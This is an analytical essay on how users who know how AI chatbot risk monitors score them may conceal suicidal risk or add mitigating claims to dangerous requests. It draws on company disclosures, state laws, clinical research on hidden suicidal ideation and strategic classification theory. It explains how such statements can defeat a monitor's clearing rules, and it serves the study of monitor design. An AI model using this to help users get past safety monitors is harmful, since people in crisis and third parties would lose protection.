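# Strategic self-presentation by users who know how an AI risk monitor scores them

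## What AI risk monitors score and how users learn the rules

An AI risk monitor is an automated system that scores a user's conversations or account for risk of harm and can trigger a changed reply, human review, a notification, a ban or a police referral. Companies that offer chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, run monitors to find signs of suicide risk, planned violence and dangerous misuse such as weapons development. A monitor usually has little beyond the conversation and the account's history, so its evidence about users is mostly text they typed themselves. A psychiatrist, by contrast, can watch a patient's face and telephone the family, and a detective can visit someone's home.

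A mitigating statement is something users say about themselves that lowers their risk score, such as a denial of intent or a claim of legitimate purpose. Such statements are often true and useful, as when a novelist asking about poisons explains that the question is for a novel. But users who know that a statement will lower their score can make it whether or not it is true. Strategic self-presentation means choosing what to say about oneself for its effect on an assessment. Users can do this without lying, for example by leaving something out.

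Two kinds of user have a reason to present themselves strategically. The first is a person in crisis who wants to avoid an intervention, such as a message to a relative, a visit from the police or a conversation that turns into a list of helplines. This person under-reports, claiming fewer symptoms than they have, and is the most likely to suffer if the monitor misses the risk. The second wants help with something dangerous and expects a refusal. This user cares most about the reply and has a motive to make a harmful request look respectable. If this works, it mostly harms other people.

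### From a flag to a consequence

OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes a pipeline with several stages. In a hypothetical case, an adult writes to ChatGPT over several evenings about a former colleague, first angrily and then to ask about the colleague's daily routine.

The chatbot responds first. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, and to answer neutral questions about violence without operational detail. The reply may therefore change before anyone at the company knows about the conversation.

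Automated detection systems also analyse what users write and how they behave. Some are classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples to score text for a category such as threats. The system flags text that scores above a threshold set by the company. Others are reasoning models, language models that work through a conversation step by step before returning a judgement. OpenAI says it also uses blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known prohibited material. In the invented case, no single message about the colleague has to look alarming. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks only become clear from a pattern within a long conversation or across several conversations.

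A trained reviewer looks at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI includes this step because software can pick up a worrying signal without capturing intent or nuance. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find a violation of the rules or pass the case on for closer review. If a user commits a bannable offence, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

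A limited subset of cases goes further, to investigators who assess the overall risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The criteria are flexible, so a user can meet them without spelling out a target, a means and a time.

A mitigating statement can have an effect at any of these stages, but the early ones matter most. The reviewer has the most context and probably the best judgement, but sees only what the software has flagged. If a statement stops the classifier from flagging a conversation, the reviewer who might have doubted the statement never sees it.

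### Trusted Contact

The published consequences are milder for people who may harm themselves. OpenAI's April post describes police referral only for harm to others. A user in distress gets local crisis resources and encouragement to contact a professional or someone they trust. In the most serious cases, the user is told to seek emergency help. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert if the system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, but the parents cannot read the conversations.

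Adults have had an optional counterpart since May. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user can nominate one other adult (aged at least 18, or 19 in South Korea), who must accept the invitation within a week to activate the feature. If the monitor detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation directly. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation, with a target of under one hour. The contact receives a brief message, by email, text or in the app, only if the reviewers find a possible serious concern. The message gives the general reason, asks the contact to check in and links to expert guidance, but includes no chat details or transcript.

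Because Trusted Contact is opt-in for adults and enrolled users can remove the contact whenever they like, people who dislike the idea don't need to mislead the monitor to avoid an alert. However, this means the feature covers people who were at some point willing to have someone reach out to them, and they may not be the ones who hide the most.

Because the early warning comes before anyone else is told, an honest user whom the software has misread can clear things up, but a user who meant what they wrote can also take it back. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how reviewers weigh what a user writes after the warning.

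### How often a flag is right

A monitor's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of the screened population that has the condition. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, and it can be calculated from the other three numbers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 are at acute risk, a base rate of 0.1%. A monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% would flag 800 of the 1,000 people at risk, along with 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990 people.

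| | At acute risk | Not at acute risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The positive predictive value is 800 divided by 10,790, or 7.4%. In general form:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

About 25 of every 27 flags fall on someone who is not at acute risk. A flag is still informative, since it raises the probability of acute risk about 74-fold, from 0.1% to 7.4%. But people who are not at risk outnumber the others by 999 to one, so even a small error rate produces many false flags. Perfect sensitivity would raise the positive predictive value only to 9.1%, while a specificity of 99.9%, which would cut false flags tenfold, would raise it to 44%. The company can usually increase a classifier's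 specificity by raising the threshold, but then it misses more of the people at risk.

The invented base rate is close to a real figure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The share of users actually at risk could be higher or lower, because the estimate leaves out people who hide a plan and may include people whose dark jokes the system misread. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure, and that the estimate may change substantially.

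In the same post, OpenAI explains the trade-off in machine-learning terms, using "precision" for positive predictive value and "recall" for sensitivity. The company says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At that base rate and with the illustrative monitor's error rates, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

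This is a good reason to have a person review each flag before it goes to the police, but it may also leave that person overworked. At ten minutes each (another invented figure), the 10,790 flags would take about 1,800 hours to review, or a week of full-time work for 45 people. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

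Reviewing flags also does nothing to correct missed cases. If reviewers check every flag and judge well, the company can calculate its positive predictive value from their decisions, but not its sensitivity, because the 200 people it missed are unidentified among 989,210 unflagged users. Each person who successfully conceals a risk moves from the 800 detected to the 200 missed and never enters the review queue, so concealment by informed users could remove much of the monitor's sensitivity without any sign of it in the company's records.

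Outsiders know even less. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred users to law enforcement over 200 times (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), but the company gave no baseline for comparison. That number could come from a monitor that catches nearly every dangerous user or one that catches hardly any.

### How the rules become known

Users can learn roughly how the monitors work without technical skill, because the companies publish a fair amount about them. Anyone who reads OpenAI's April post learns that reviewers consider behaviour over time and can still refer a user to the police when the target and timing are vague. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported that OpenAI will also publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Some announced rules leave little room for strategic self-presentation about intent. According to Rijo, teenagers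 on ChatGPT will lose access to practical weapons details even when they show no sign of violent intent, so they will have no reason to profess good intentions but will have a reason to pass for adults.

The companies do not publish how their monitors score users. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a commentary by a technology entrepreneur, Brinsa (2026) complains that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold. The complaint is fair for honest users who want to know where they stand. But a published threshold would also help the users the monitor is meant to catch, and Brinsa's argument would be stronger if it addressed this.

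Warnings inside the chat are more specific than any policy page. A helpline message usually appears soon after the words that prompted it, so users learn something about what the system reacts to. They also learn the consequence from the Trusted Contact warning. Both messages exist for good reasons, and a company could hardly remove them just to hide how its monitor works.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve US state laws on companion chatbots require operators to have protocols that detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer users to crisis resources. Some of the laws also require operators to post the protocols online. At the time of the review, on 1 September 2026, the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in effect, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. The laws of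 Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require escalation procedures for users with repeated or severe crisis indicators, so anyone who reads those laws can learn that repetition counts.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to a comparison chart by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026). It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. An operator may not let such a chatbot engage with users without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal ideation to a crisis service. Section 22602(b)(2) requires the operator to publish details of the protocol on its website.

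The protocol that operators must publish under that section mainly covers what the chatbot produces and when it refers the user to help, so it reveals less about detection than it may seem to. Protocols for detecting suicidal ideation appear in section 22603, which requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. The reports must include the number of crisis referrals issued in the preceding calendar year, and the office must post data from them online. The statute also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase it does not define.

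The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) is more demanding. From 1 January 2027, operators must disclose the details of their protocols on their websites and inside the app, expressly including the safeguards they use to detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm. They must also disclose the number of crisis referrals in the preceding year. Neither statute mentions thresholds or the weight a classifier gives to any kind of statement, and an operator could probably comply with a description as general as OpenAI's. Neither statute requires an estimate of how often the monitor is right. A count of referrals, like OpenAI's count of police reports, does not include the people the monitor missed.

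News of arrests probably reaches more people than any of these documents. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes one case. On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. Investigators wrote in the arrest report that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, that the statements went to a human review team because of their severity, and that the team reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home. Court records list a felony charge, filed on 30 September, under a Florida statute on written threats of mass shooting or terrorism. She later said that she uses AI like a diary, according to the sheriff, who told the public that "you are never truly anonymous". The local station WINK News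 reported the arrest on 30 September, and other outlets spread the story in October.

Brinsa recounts an earlier case, from August, in which a Claude user in San Francisco claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as the target. Anthropic banned the account and, four days after the messages, told the police. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and as of early September the police had not arrested him. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident database, describes a separate arrest the same month, after OpenAI reported a ChatGPT user to the FBI over plans to murder an ex-girlfriend.

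These reports give readers a rough idea of the pipeline, which may be wrong in places. The remark about key phrases comes from sheriff's investigators, and Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case when Constantin wrote. A reader could easily conclude that a monitor is a list of forbidden words, but OpenAI's account of its own system emphasizes context and patterns over time. Strategic users act on what they believe about the scoring, so even a mistaken belief can change what they say.

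The same goes for what users tell each other. There is little systematic evidence on how such advice circulates, but the public reaction to OpenAI's disclosure that it reports some chats to the police gives some sense of how people feel. The technology site Futurism collected responses from people who objected to the surveillance. It also raised the possibility that a strategic user might try to trigger the monitor, by posing as someone else and typing violent threats to get that person's home raided. Many of the commenters worried that armed officers with little training in de-escalation would turn up at a mental health crisis. OpenAI later linked police referral to harm to others, but a suicidal user who has heard only that chats may be reported has no particular reason to know that.

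## Why people in crisis deny or play down their risk

Suicidal people hid their thoughts from doctors and therapists long before there were chatbots, so most of the evidence on why a user might mislead a monitor comes from clinics, surveys and the military. Suicidal ideation is the clinical term for thoughts of suicide, from a wish to be dead to a worked-out plan. Asking about ideation is a standard part of assessing risk, but it only works if patients are having such thoughts at the time and admit to them.

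### How often people who die had spoken of suicide

McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, treated expressed suicidal ideation like a medical test for later suicide. They pooled 71 studies published between 1961 and 2017, covering 4,669,303 people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. They sorted the people in each study by whether they had expressed ideation when assessed and whether they later died by suicide, which gives a two-by-two table like the one for the invented monitor above.

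The pooled sensitivity was 41%, so of every 100 people who died, about 59 had expressed no suicidal thoughts at the assessment. The specificity was 86%, meaning that 14 of every 100 people who did not die by suicide had expressed such thoughts. The odds ratio was 3.41: the odds of suicide were 3.41 times as high among people who had expressed ideation as among those who had not. (McHugh and colleagues pooled each measure separately, so the three numbers don't quite fit together arithmetically.)

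| Setting | Studies | Odds ratio | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71 | 3.41 | 41% | 86% | 1.7% |
| Current or former psychiatric patients | 58 | 3.23 | 46% | 81% | 3.9% |
| Other settings | 13 | 3.86 | 22% | 96% | 0.3% |

The positive predictive values come only from the 29 studies that followed people forward in time, for 9.1 years on average. They are low mainly because suicide is rare, even among psychiatric patients.

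The bottom row is probably the most relevant to a chatbot. It covers general practice, the general population, the military and prisons, where nearly four in five of the people who later died by suicide had not expressed suicidal ideation. Ideation was a worse test outside psychiatry, the opposite of what McHugh and colleagues had expected. Sensitivity rose with the share of a sample that expressed ideation, which alone explained 58% of the variation in sensitivity between studies. Where more people talk about suicide, the test identifies more of those who die by it, but also flags more people who don't. A company faces much the same trade-off when it sets a classifier's threshold.

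The results behind these averages varied widely. Sensitivity in individual studies ranged from 0 to 97%. The 95% prediction interval for the odds ratio, the range where a new study's result would be expected to fall, was 0.42 to 28.1. At the bottom of that range, people who had expressed ideation would be less likely to die by suicide than people who had not. Studies that asked about ideation in a structured way found a somewhat weaker association than those that relied on clinical judgement, though the difference could be due to chance. Suicide plans had a stronger association with later death (an odds ratio of 8.51), but only four studies reported on them.

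### Hiding thoughts or not having them

Some of the 59% who reported no suicidal thoughts may have had none when asked, as McHugh and colleagues point out, so the figure can't be read as the share of people who lied. Ideation can come and go over short periods, and the studies measured it at the start of a follow-up that often lasted years. A man who truthfully says no in March and becomes suicidal in October counts as a missed case, just as he would if he had lied. Most of the studies were also unclear about how ideation was assessed, so some of the people recorded as having none may never have been asked about it directly.

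A denial of suicidal ideation is more likely to have been false when given if the person died soon afterward. Obegi (2021), in *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation*, reviewed 22 papers and found that about half of the people who died by suicide had denied ideation in the preceding week or month, as had about 30% of those who attempted suicide. Berman, in *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, studied the last 30 days of 157 patients who died by suicide. Two-thirds had denied ideation when last asked, according to a summary in Roske, Ragnini and colleagues (2026), *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*. But a month is still long enough for a crisis to begin and end. Obegi's review also describes the range of findings without pooling them statistically.

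The stronger evidence of concealment comes from people known to have suicidal thoughts. Obegi's review found that about 50% of them denied the thoughts in interviews. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (Psychiatric News, 2021) reports that in one of the reviewed studies, nearly 60% of the people who disclosed suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Some of them may have felt better by then, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Obegi says "the problem is us" and blames the way professionals ask.

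Some people, though, deny suicidal thoughts on a form but admit them when a counsellor carefully asks again. *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017) cites a study of 355 clients at a college counselling centre in which 13.8% denied ideation on the intake questionnaire and then admitted it to a counsellor during a full assessment.

Other researchers have asked people whether they hide suicidal thoughts. In an earlier survey that Blanchard describes, 31% of 547 therapy clients said they had at some point lied to their therapist about such thoughts. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* covers two online surveys of 2,011 and 2,499 people, in which 37.8% and 37.0% of those who had experienced suicidality had withheld it from their clinician. Life in Mind's *Non disclosing youth* summarizes an Australian study of 513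 people aged 16 to 25 who had thought about suicide and been in therapy, 39% of whom had never told their clinician. Withholding is broader than denying, since it includes people whose clinician never asked. The respondents are also all living, and most will never attempt suicide, so they may not resemble the people who die.

Interviews with people who denied suicidal ideation shortly before an attempt come closest to answering the objection. In *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, Richards and colleagues searched a US health system's records for patients who had reported no ideation on a standard depression questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days, and asked them why they had reported none. One reason was fear of what would happen if they disclosed, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During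 Doctor Visits* (2018).

Perhaps a third to a half of people with suicidal thoughts who are in contact with a professional deliberately conceal those thoughts. It is not known how much of McHugh and colleagues' 59% is due to deliberate concealment.

### What people fear will happen

Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, asked 66 psychotherapy clients who had concealed suicidal ideation to explain why in short written answers. Seventy percent said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, mainly involuntary hospitalisation, which they expected to follow from disclosing even mild suicidal thoughts. Shame and embarrassment were lesser reasons. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled.

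Blanchard's dissertation, from the same survey project, gives more detail on a larger sample of 107. Without prompting, 56 (52%) named hospitalisation as a reason. Twelve wanted to avoid medication or a change in it, and nine did not want other people to find out. Eighteen wanted to keep control of the therapy, often because they thought discussing suicide would crowd out the problems they had come to talk about. Only nine said they were protecting their freedom to end their lives, and none of them described an imminent threat. Most of these people were trying to avoid the response to disclosure and stated no plan that required secrecy.

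Fear of consequences also seems to set suicidal thoughts apart from other things people hide in therapy. When Blanchard offered a list of reasons, 73% of 60 clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts chose practical consequences, compared with 14% of 612 clients who had been dishonest about something else. The two groups chose embarrassment or shame almost equally often, at 62% and 61%.

In the two large online surveys, however, embarrassment was the most common reason, ticked by about seven in ten of the people who had withheld something from a clinician. But those respondents had withheld at least one of four things (depression, suicidality, abuse or sexual assault), and they chose their reasons from a list. Blanchard's results suggest that the format matters a good deal. Only 16% of people who concealed suicidality mentioned embarrassment or shame in their own words, but 62% chose it from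 a list, while 73% gave practical consequences in both formats. People may find shame embarrassing to write about, in which case the open answers understate it.

Confidentiality is a related worry. In the Australian study *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022), 25.9% of participants were concerned that a professional would not keep the information confidential. About 16% believed the thoughts would pass, and a similar share said that other mental health problems interfered more with their lives.

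Some of Blanchard's respondents had learned how the system works. One wrote that everyone they had met with experience of mental health care "knows exactly what to say" around therapists. Another had worked out that they could discuss suicide to some degree, but still did not know what a given clinician would count as an immediate risk. An AI risk monitor faces the same kind of strategic self-presentation, from people who know something about the scoring and worry about the part they don't know. Blanchard and Farber think many clients have exaggerated or inaccurate ideas about what disclosure leads to, and recommend that therapists explain clearly what triggers hospitalisation.

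In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* (2025), Litschi, Lancaster and colleagues' study of clinicians with military-affiliated clients, participants described telling clients that suicidal thoughts don't necessarily mean a trip to hospital, and that any decision about hospital would come without surprises. This ought to reassure people who overestimate the danger of speaking, but it also shows everyone else which disclosures could lead to hospital. Blanchard asked 64 concealers what their therapist could do to make honesty easier. Twenty wanted a promise not to report them, and eight wanted to know the triggers in advance. One of them wanted to hear the protocol beforehand "so I can decide how comfortable I am sharing". Ten wanted the therapist to ask them directly, and thirteen said that nothing would help.

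All of this evidence comes from small and rather unrepresentative samples. Blanchard recruited through Craigslist, a classified advertising site, and the sample under-represented men and minorities and mixed mild and severe risk in unknown proportions. People explaining a past lie may also choose the most flattering explanation, and a fear of being locked up could be easier to admit than shame.

### Admitting some of it

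Many people admit to part of their risk and hide the rest. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes patients who admit to suicidal thoughts but falsely deny having a plan, and others who admit to a plan but hide a past attempt. In *I just held it to myself*, a study of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviours around pregnancy and birth, one participant told a therapist about the thoughts but, fearing hospitalisation, never mentioned being close to acting on them. Another was sure she was in no danger but played down thoughts of self-harm because she expected her providers to commit her before trying therapy or medication.

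These two people would look alike to a monitor because both acknowledged something and then played it down, but only one of them was close to acting. The second woman's account of her symptoms was misleading, but its underlying message, that she was not going to kill herself, was true by her own report. A company that treated every understatement as a sign of hidden danger would misjudge her.

People have more reason to play down their risk once an intervention has begun. Psychiatric inpatients know that staff are unlikely to discharge them while they still have suicidal thoughts, and some may pretend the thoughts have stopped in order to leave, a problem raised in *A qualitative analysis of suicidal psychiatric inpatients views and expectations*. A user who has just learned that someone may be told about their messages has a similar reason to take them back.

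Strobel (2026), in *When the clinician becomes the manager*, argues that care built around controlling a patient can lead the patient to keep attending and complete the safety plan while hiding their intent. This is a prediction for others to test, and Strobel presents no new data. Much of the argument relies on Blanchard and Farber's 66 clients. If the prediction is right, a user who keeps chatting pleasantly and accepts every suggestion gives a monitor weaker evidence of low risk than it might seem.

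### Lying to therapists as a genre on TikTok

People in a study on concealment may also conceal things from the researchers. Roske and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by studying TikTok posts. In January 2025 they downloaded the 25 most viewed English-language videos for each of four searches about lying to therapists or doctors. They excluded two videos made by clinicians, which left 98 with about 73 million views in total.

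Ninety of the videos gave a reason. In 31 of them (34%), creators presented disclosure as leading to punishment, and in 17 they said they wanted to avoid hospital. Nine creators said they had ended up in hospital because they had been honest. In 28 videos, creators wanted to manage how other people felt or what they thought, such as by not upsetting a therapist or disappointing a parent. Roske and colleagues did not find shame as a theme, but they note that people who feel a lot of it are unlikely to post a video.

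The figures are weak evidence of how common each motive is among patients generally, because the search terms selected for people who lie, TikTok's users are mostly young, and nobody could check whether the stories were true. Creators often didn't state their symptoms, partly because TikTok censors words such as "suicide". The videos do show that patients tell very large audiences that honesty leads to hospitalization. Nobody knows whether this makes viewers less willing to talk to their own therapists, and Roske and colleagues suggest research on the question.

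### What a name on the form does

If fear of consequences drives concealment, people should admit to more when nobody can trace their answers to them. US soldiers offer a good test because they have to complete a health assessment in the 30 days before they return from deployment, and their answers go into their medical records. Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* describes how Christopher Warner, an army colonel, and eight colleagues asked 2,500 members of a brigade about to leave Iraq to answer the same mental health questions on an anonymous form as well, and 1,712 agreed.

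On the routine form, 1.2% of soldiers reported suicidal ideation, compared with 4.7% on the anonymous form. The share who met the criteria for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) rose from 4.2% to 12.1%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the routine screening identified about a quarter of the soldiers who would report suicidal thoughts anonymously. Soldiers feared stigma and damage to their careers, and many also believed that a positive result would delay their journey home, although this was never official army policy.

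One weakness of the comparison is that soldiers chose whether to do the anonymous survey, so those with something to say may have been keener to take part. But the timing is much better than in the studies of people who later died. The two forms covered the same brigade at about the same time, so thoughts that came and went over months cannot explain the gap.

In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) came closer to an experiment. In early 2009 they surveyed British personnel in Iraq, alternating between an anonymous questionnaire and one that asked for a name, date of birth, service number and address. Of 612 people approached, 611 completed it, so self-selection was hardly an issue. The rate of probable PTSD was 4.8% on the anonymous version and 1.7% on the named one. For common mental disorders such as anxiety and depression,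 the rates were 22.9% and 18.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The PTSD result rests on 15 people against five, and neither of the mental health scales measured suicidal ideation. Still, some people who had to write their names on the form apparently underreported their symptoms, even though the researchers had told everyone that commanders would not see individual answers and that no one would be referred for care. On the anonymous version, 46.6% agreed that they would be seen as weak if they had a mental health problem, against 34.2% on the named version, so having to give their names seems to have made people less willing to admit even that they worried about stigma.

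A chatbot falls somewhere between the two forms. Using one can feel like writing in a diary, as the woman arrested in Florida said, but the company may well be able to identify the user. Users who think their chats are private have little reason to present themselves strategically. Those who have heard about monitors may treat the chatbot more like the army's official form, and some critics predict that reporting will silence them altogether.

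### Sophie Rottenberg

*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (MPR News, 2026) carries NPR's account of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst who confided in a chatbot but not in the people around her. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her therapist had no idea that she was suicidal. Her parents knew that she was anxious and depressed, and her father, a psychologist who studies depression, had helped her find care, but neither they nor her best friend knew how bad it was.

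Months later the friend looked through Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Rottenberg had used it mostly for everyday things such as recipes and job applications, but she had also set it up as a therapist called Harry, using a prompt shared on Reddit. She told it she was having suicidal thoughts. It advised her to seek professional support and gave her a crisis line number, but it did not persuade her to tell her therapist. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought the chatbot should have asked why Rottenberg was reluctant to talk to anyone else, and that it had failed to recognise her shame. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, also describes shame in her daughter, who had always been successful and saw falling apart as a failure.

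The case shows that a person can tell a chatbot what they hide from a trained professional, which partly counters the worry that a monitor receives only what users want to reveal. But this happened more than a year before OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, and nobody can know whether Rottenberg would have written the same things if she had expected a message to go to her parents.

Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have come out in her relationships with people, and that she might still be alive. She may be right, but many people hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists before chatbots existed, and one case cannot show what Rottenberg would have done without one or how often people confide in a chatbot this way. Her family learned what she had written to ChatGPT because a friend happened to look at the log. Someone who hid the same thoughts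 from ChatGPT as well would have left no such record.

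## What a mitigating statement is worth once users know it counts

A denial of intent is evidence of safety only if people at risk make it less often than other people do. The likelihood ratio is the share of people at risk who make the denial, divided by the share of other people who make it. At a ratio of 1, the denial provides no information, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the more reassuring the denial is. The ratio depends on how people behave, so it can change when they find out how the monitor uses the denial.

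### A rule that clears flagged users

The invented monitor flagged 800 of the 1,000 users at acute risk and 9,990 of the other 999,000. Suppose the company reduces its reviewers' work by having the monitor clear any flagged user who makes a certain mitigating statement. At first, nobody outside the company knows about this rule. Only 10% of the flagged users at risk make the statement, compared with 60% of the other flagged users, who mostly make it because it is true. The statement's likelihood ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.17.

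The rule clears 80 of the 800 people at risk, leaving 720 true alarms, and 5,994 of the 9,990 others, leaving 3,996 false alarms. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%, but the positive predictive value doubles to 15.3% and the reviewers have fewer than half as many conversations to read, a trade-off many companies would accept.

Once users, including honest ones, learn that the statement helps, 70% of the flagged users at risk and 80% of the others make it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.70 ÷ 0.80, or 0.88. The rule clears 560 of the 800 flagged users at risk, leaving 240, and 7,992 of the 9,990 others, leaving 1,998. The monitor now finds 240 of the 1,000 people at acute risk, a sensitivity of 24%.

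| | No clearing rule | Rule unknown to users | Rule known to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk flagged users who make the statement | – | 10% | 70% |
| Other flagged users who make it | – | 60% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio | – | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| True alarms left | 800 | 720 | 240 |
| False alarms left | 9,990 | 3,996 | 1,998 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 72% | 24% |
| Positive predictive value | 7.4% | 15.3% | 10.7% |

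Multiplying the odds that a flagged user is at risk by the likelihood ratio gives the odds for users the rule clears. Among flagged users, the odds are 800 to 9,990, or 0.080. A ratio of 0.17 lowers them to 0.013, so about one cleared user in 76 is at risk. A ratio of 0.88 lowers them only to 0.070, or one cleared user in 15. That is barely better than the rate of about one in 13 among all flagged users, yet the monitor still clears everyone who makes the statement.

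If the company had discarded flags at random until 2,238 were left, it would have kept about 166 of the people at risk. The clearing rule keeps 240, so the statement still has some value. Before users knew the rule, it kept 720, while discarding the same number of flags at random would have kept 350.

The company could easily miss the change, because a higher share of the remaining alarms is correct than before it introduced the rule. To recalculate the likelihood ratio, someone would have to read a sample of the cleared conversations as well.

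### The best response to a published rule

Computer scientists study this kind of problem under the name strategic classification: the study of classifiers whose subjects change what the classifier sees in order to get a better result. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set it out as a game with two moves. The designer goes first and publishes a rule, f, which takes a person's features (whatever the classifier can see of them) and returns +1 for the result the person wants or −1 for the other one. A person whose real features are x then decides what to present. They choose the x′ that maximises

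f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c(x, x′) is the cost of presenting x′ when the truth is x. The designer wants the result to match what the person really is, and chooses f knowing that people will respond to it.

Going from the bad result (−1) to the good one (+1) is worth 2, so someone who would otherwise get the bad result changes their features only if the change costs less than 2. Someone who already gets the good result changes nothing. In one example from Hardt and colleagues, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used this number to select pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads. The number would then no longer predict how well a child does, which is an instance of what economists call Goodhart's law.

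When it takes effort for people to raise their scores, the designer can compensate by raising the threshold. Suppose people are willing to raise their scores by up to 2 points to be accepted, and the designer wants to accept everyone whose true score is above 10. A threshold of 10 would let in anyone with a true score above 8, so the designer sets it at 12, which lets in only people above 10. But deserving people with true scores between 10 and 12 now have to work for a result they were already entitled to, and this extra effort is known as social burden.

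No threshold helps with a feature that people can change effortlessly. For a broad class of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues proved that any rule can be replaced by one that performs equally well and uses only what is hard to change. They tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to a malicious site defeats the purpose of sending it, so the link remains good evidence. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the spammers did only a little gaming. By the same reasoning, a mitigating statement to a chatbot is weaker evidence than a dangerous question, because a user can add the statement in one sentence but can't leave out the question without giving up the answer.

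Taken literally, the model predicts a worse outcome than the invented figures in the example. Every flagged user who wants to be cleared makes the statement, so both shares rise to 100%, the likelihood ratio becomes 1 and the monitor clears everyone. The example's figures of 70% and 80% assume that something stops some users from making the statement.

Real signals do seem to fade in this way. In *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) studied words that readers associate with language models, such as "delve". The frequency of these words in the abstracts of scientific papers on arXiv rose after the release of ChatGPT and then fell, perhaps because people had learned to recognise them, though newer models may also have used different words. Jagadeesan and colleagues found that this rise and fall had become more common than in earlier periods of the past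 decade.

They also built a model of writers who can remove the telltale words before anyone sees the text. In the model, introducing a detector never increases the feature it penalises, but it can lead some writers to use the language model more, because they can now edit out the words that gave them away. A company that judged its monitor by how many alarming phrases users type could be similarly misled, because the phrases would become rarer whether or not the users were safer.

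### When free statements still mean something

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on what the sender says, where the action affects them both. A user who asks a dangerous question is a simple case of such a sender, because they want the answer whatever their purpose is. If one statement got better results than another, everybody who wanted the answer would make it, including the people it was meant to exclude, and the company would have no reason to believe it.

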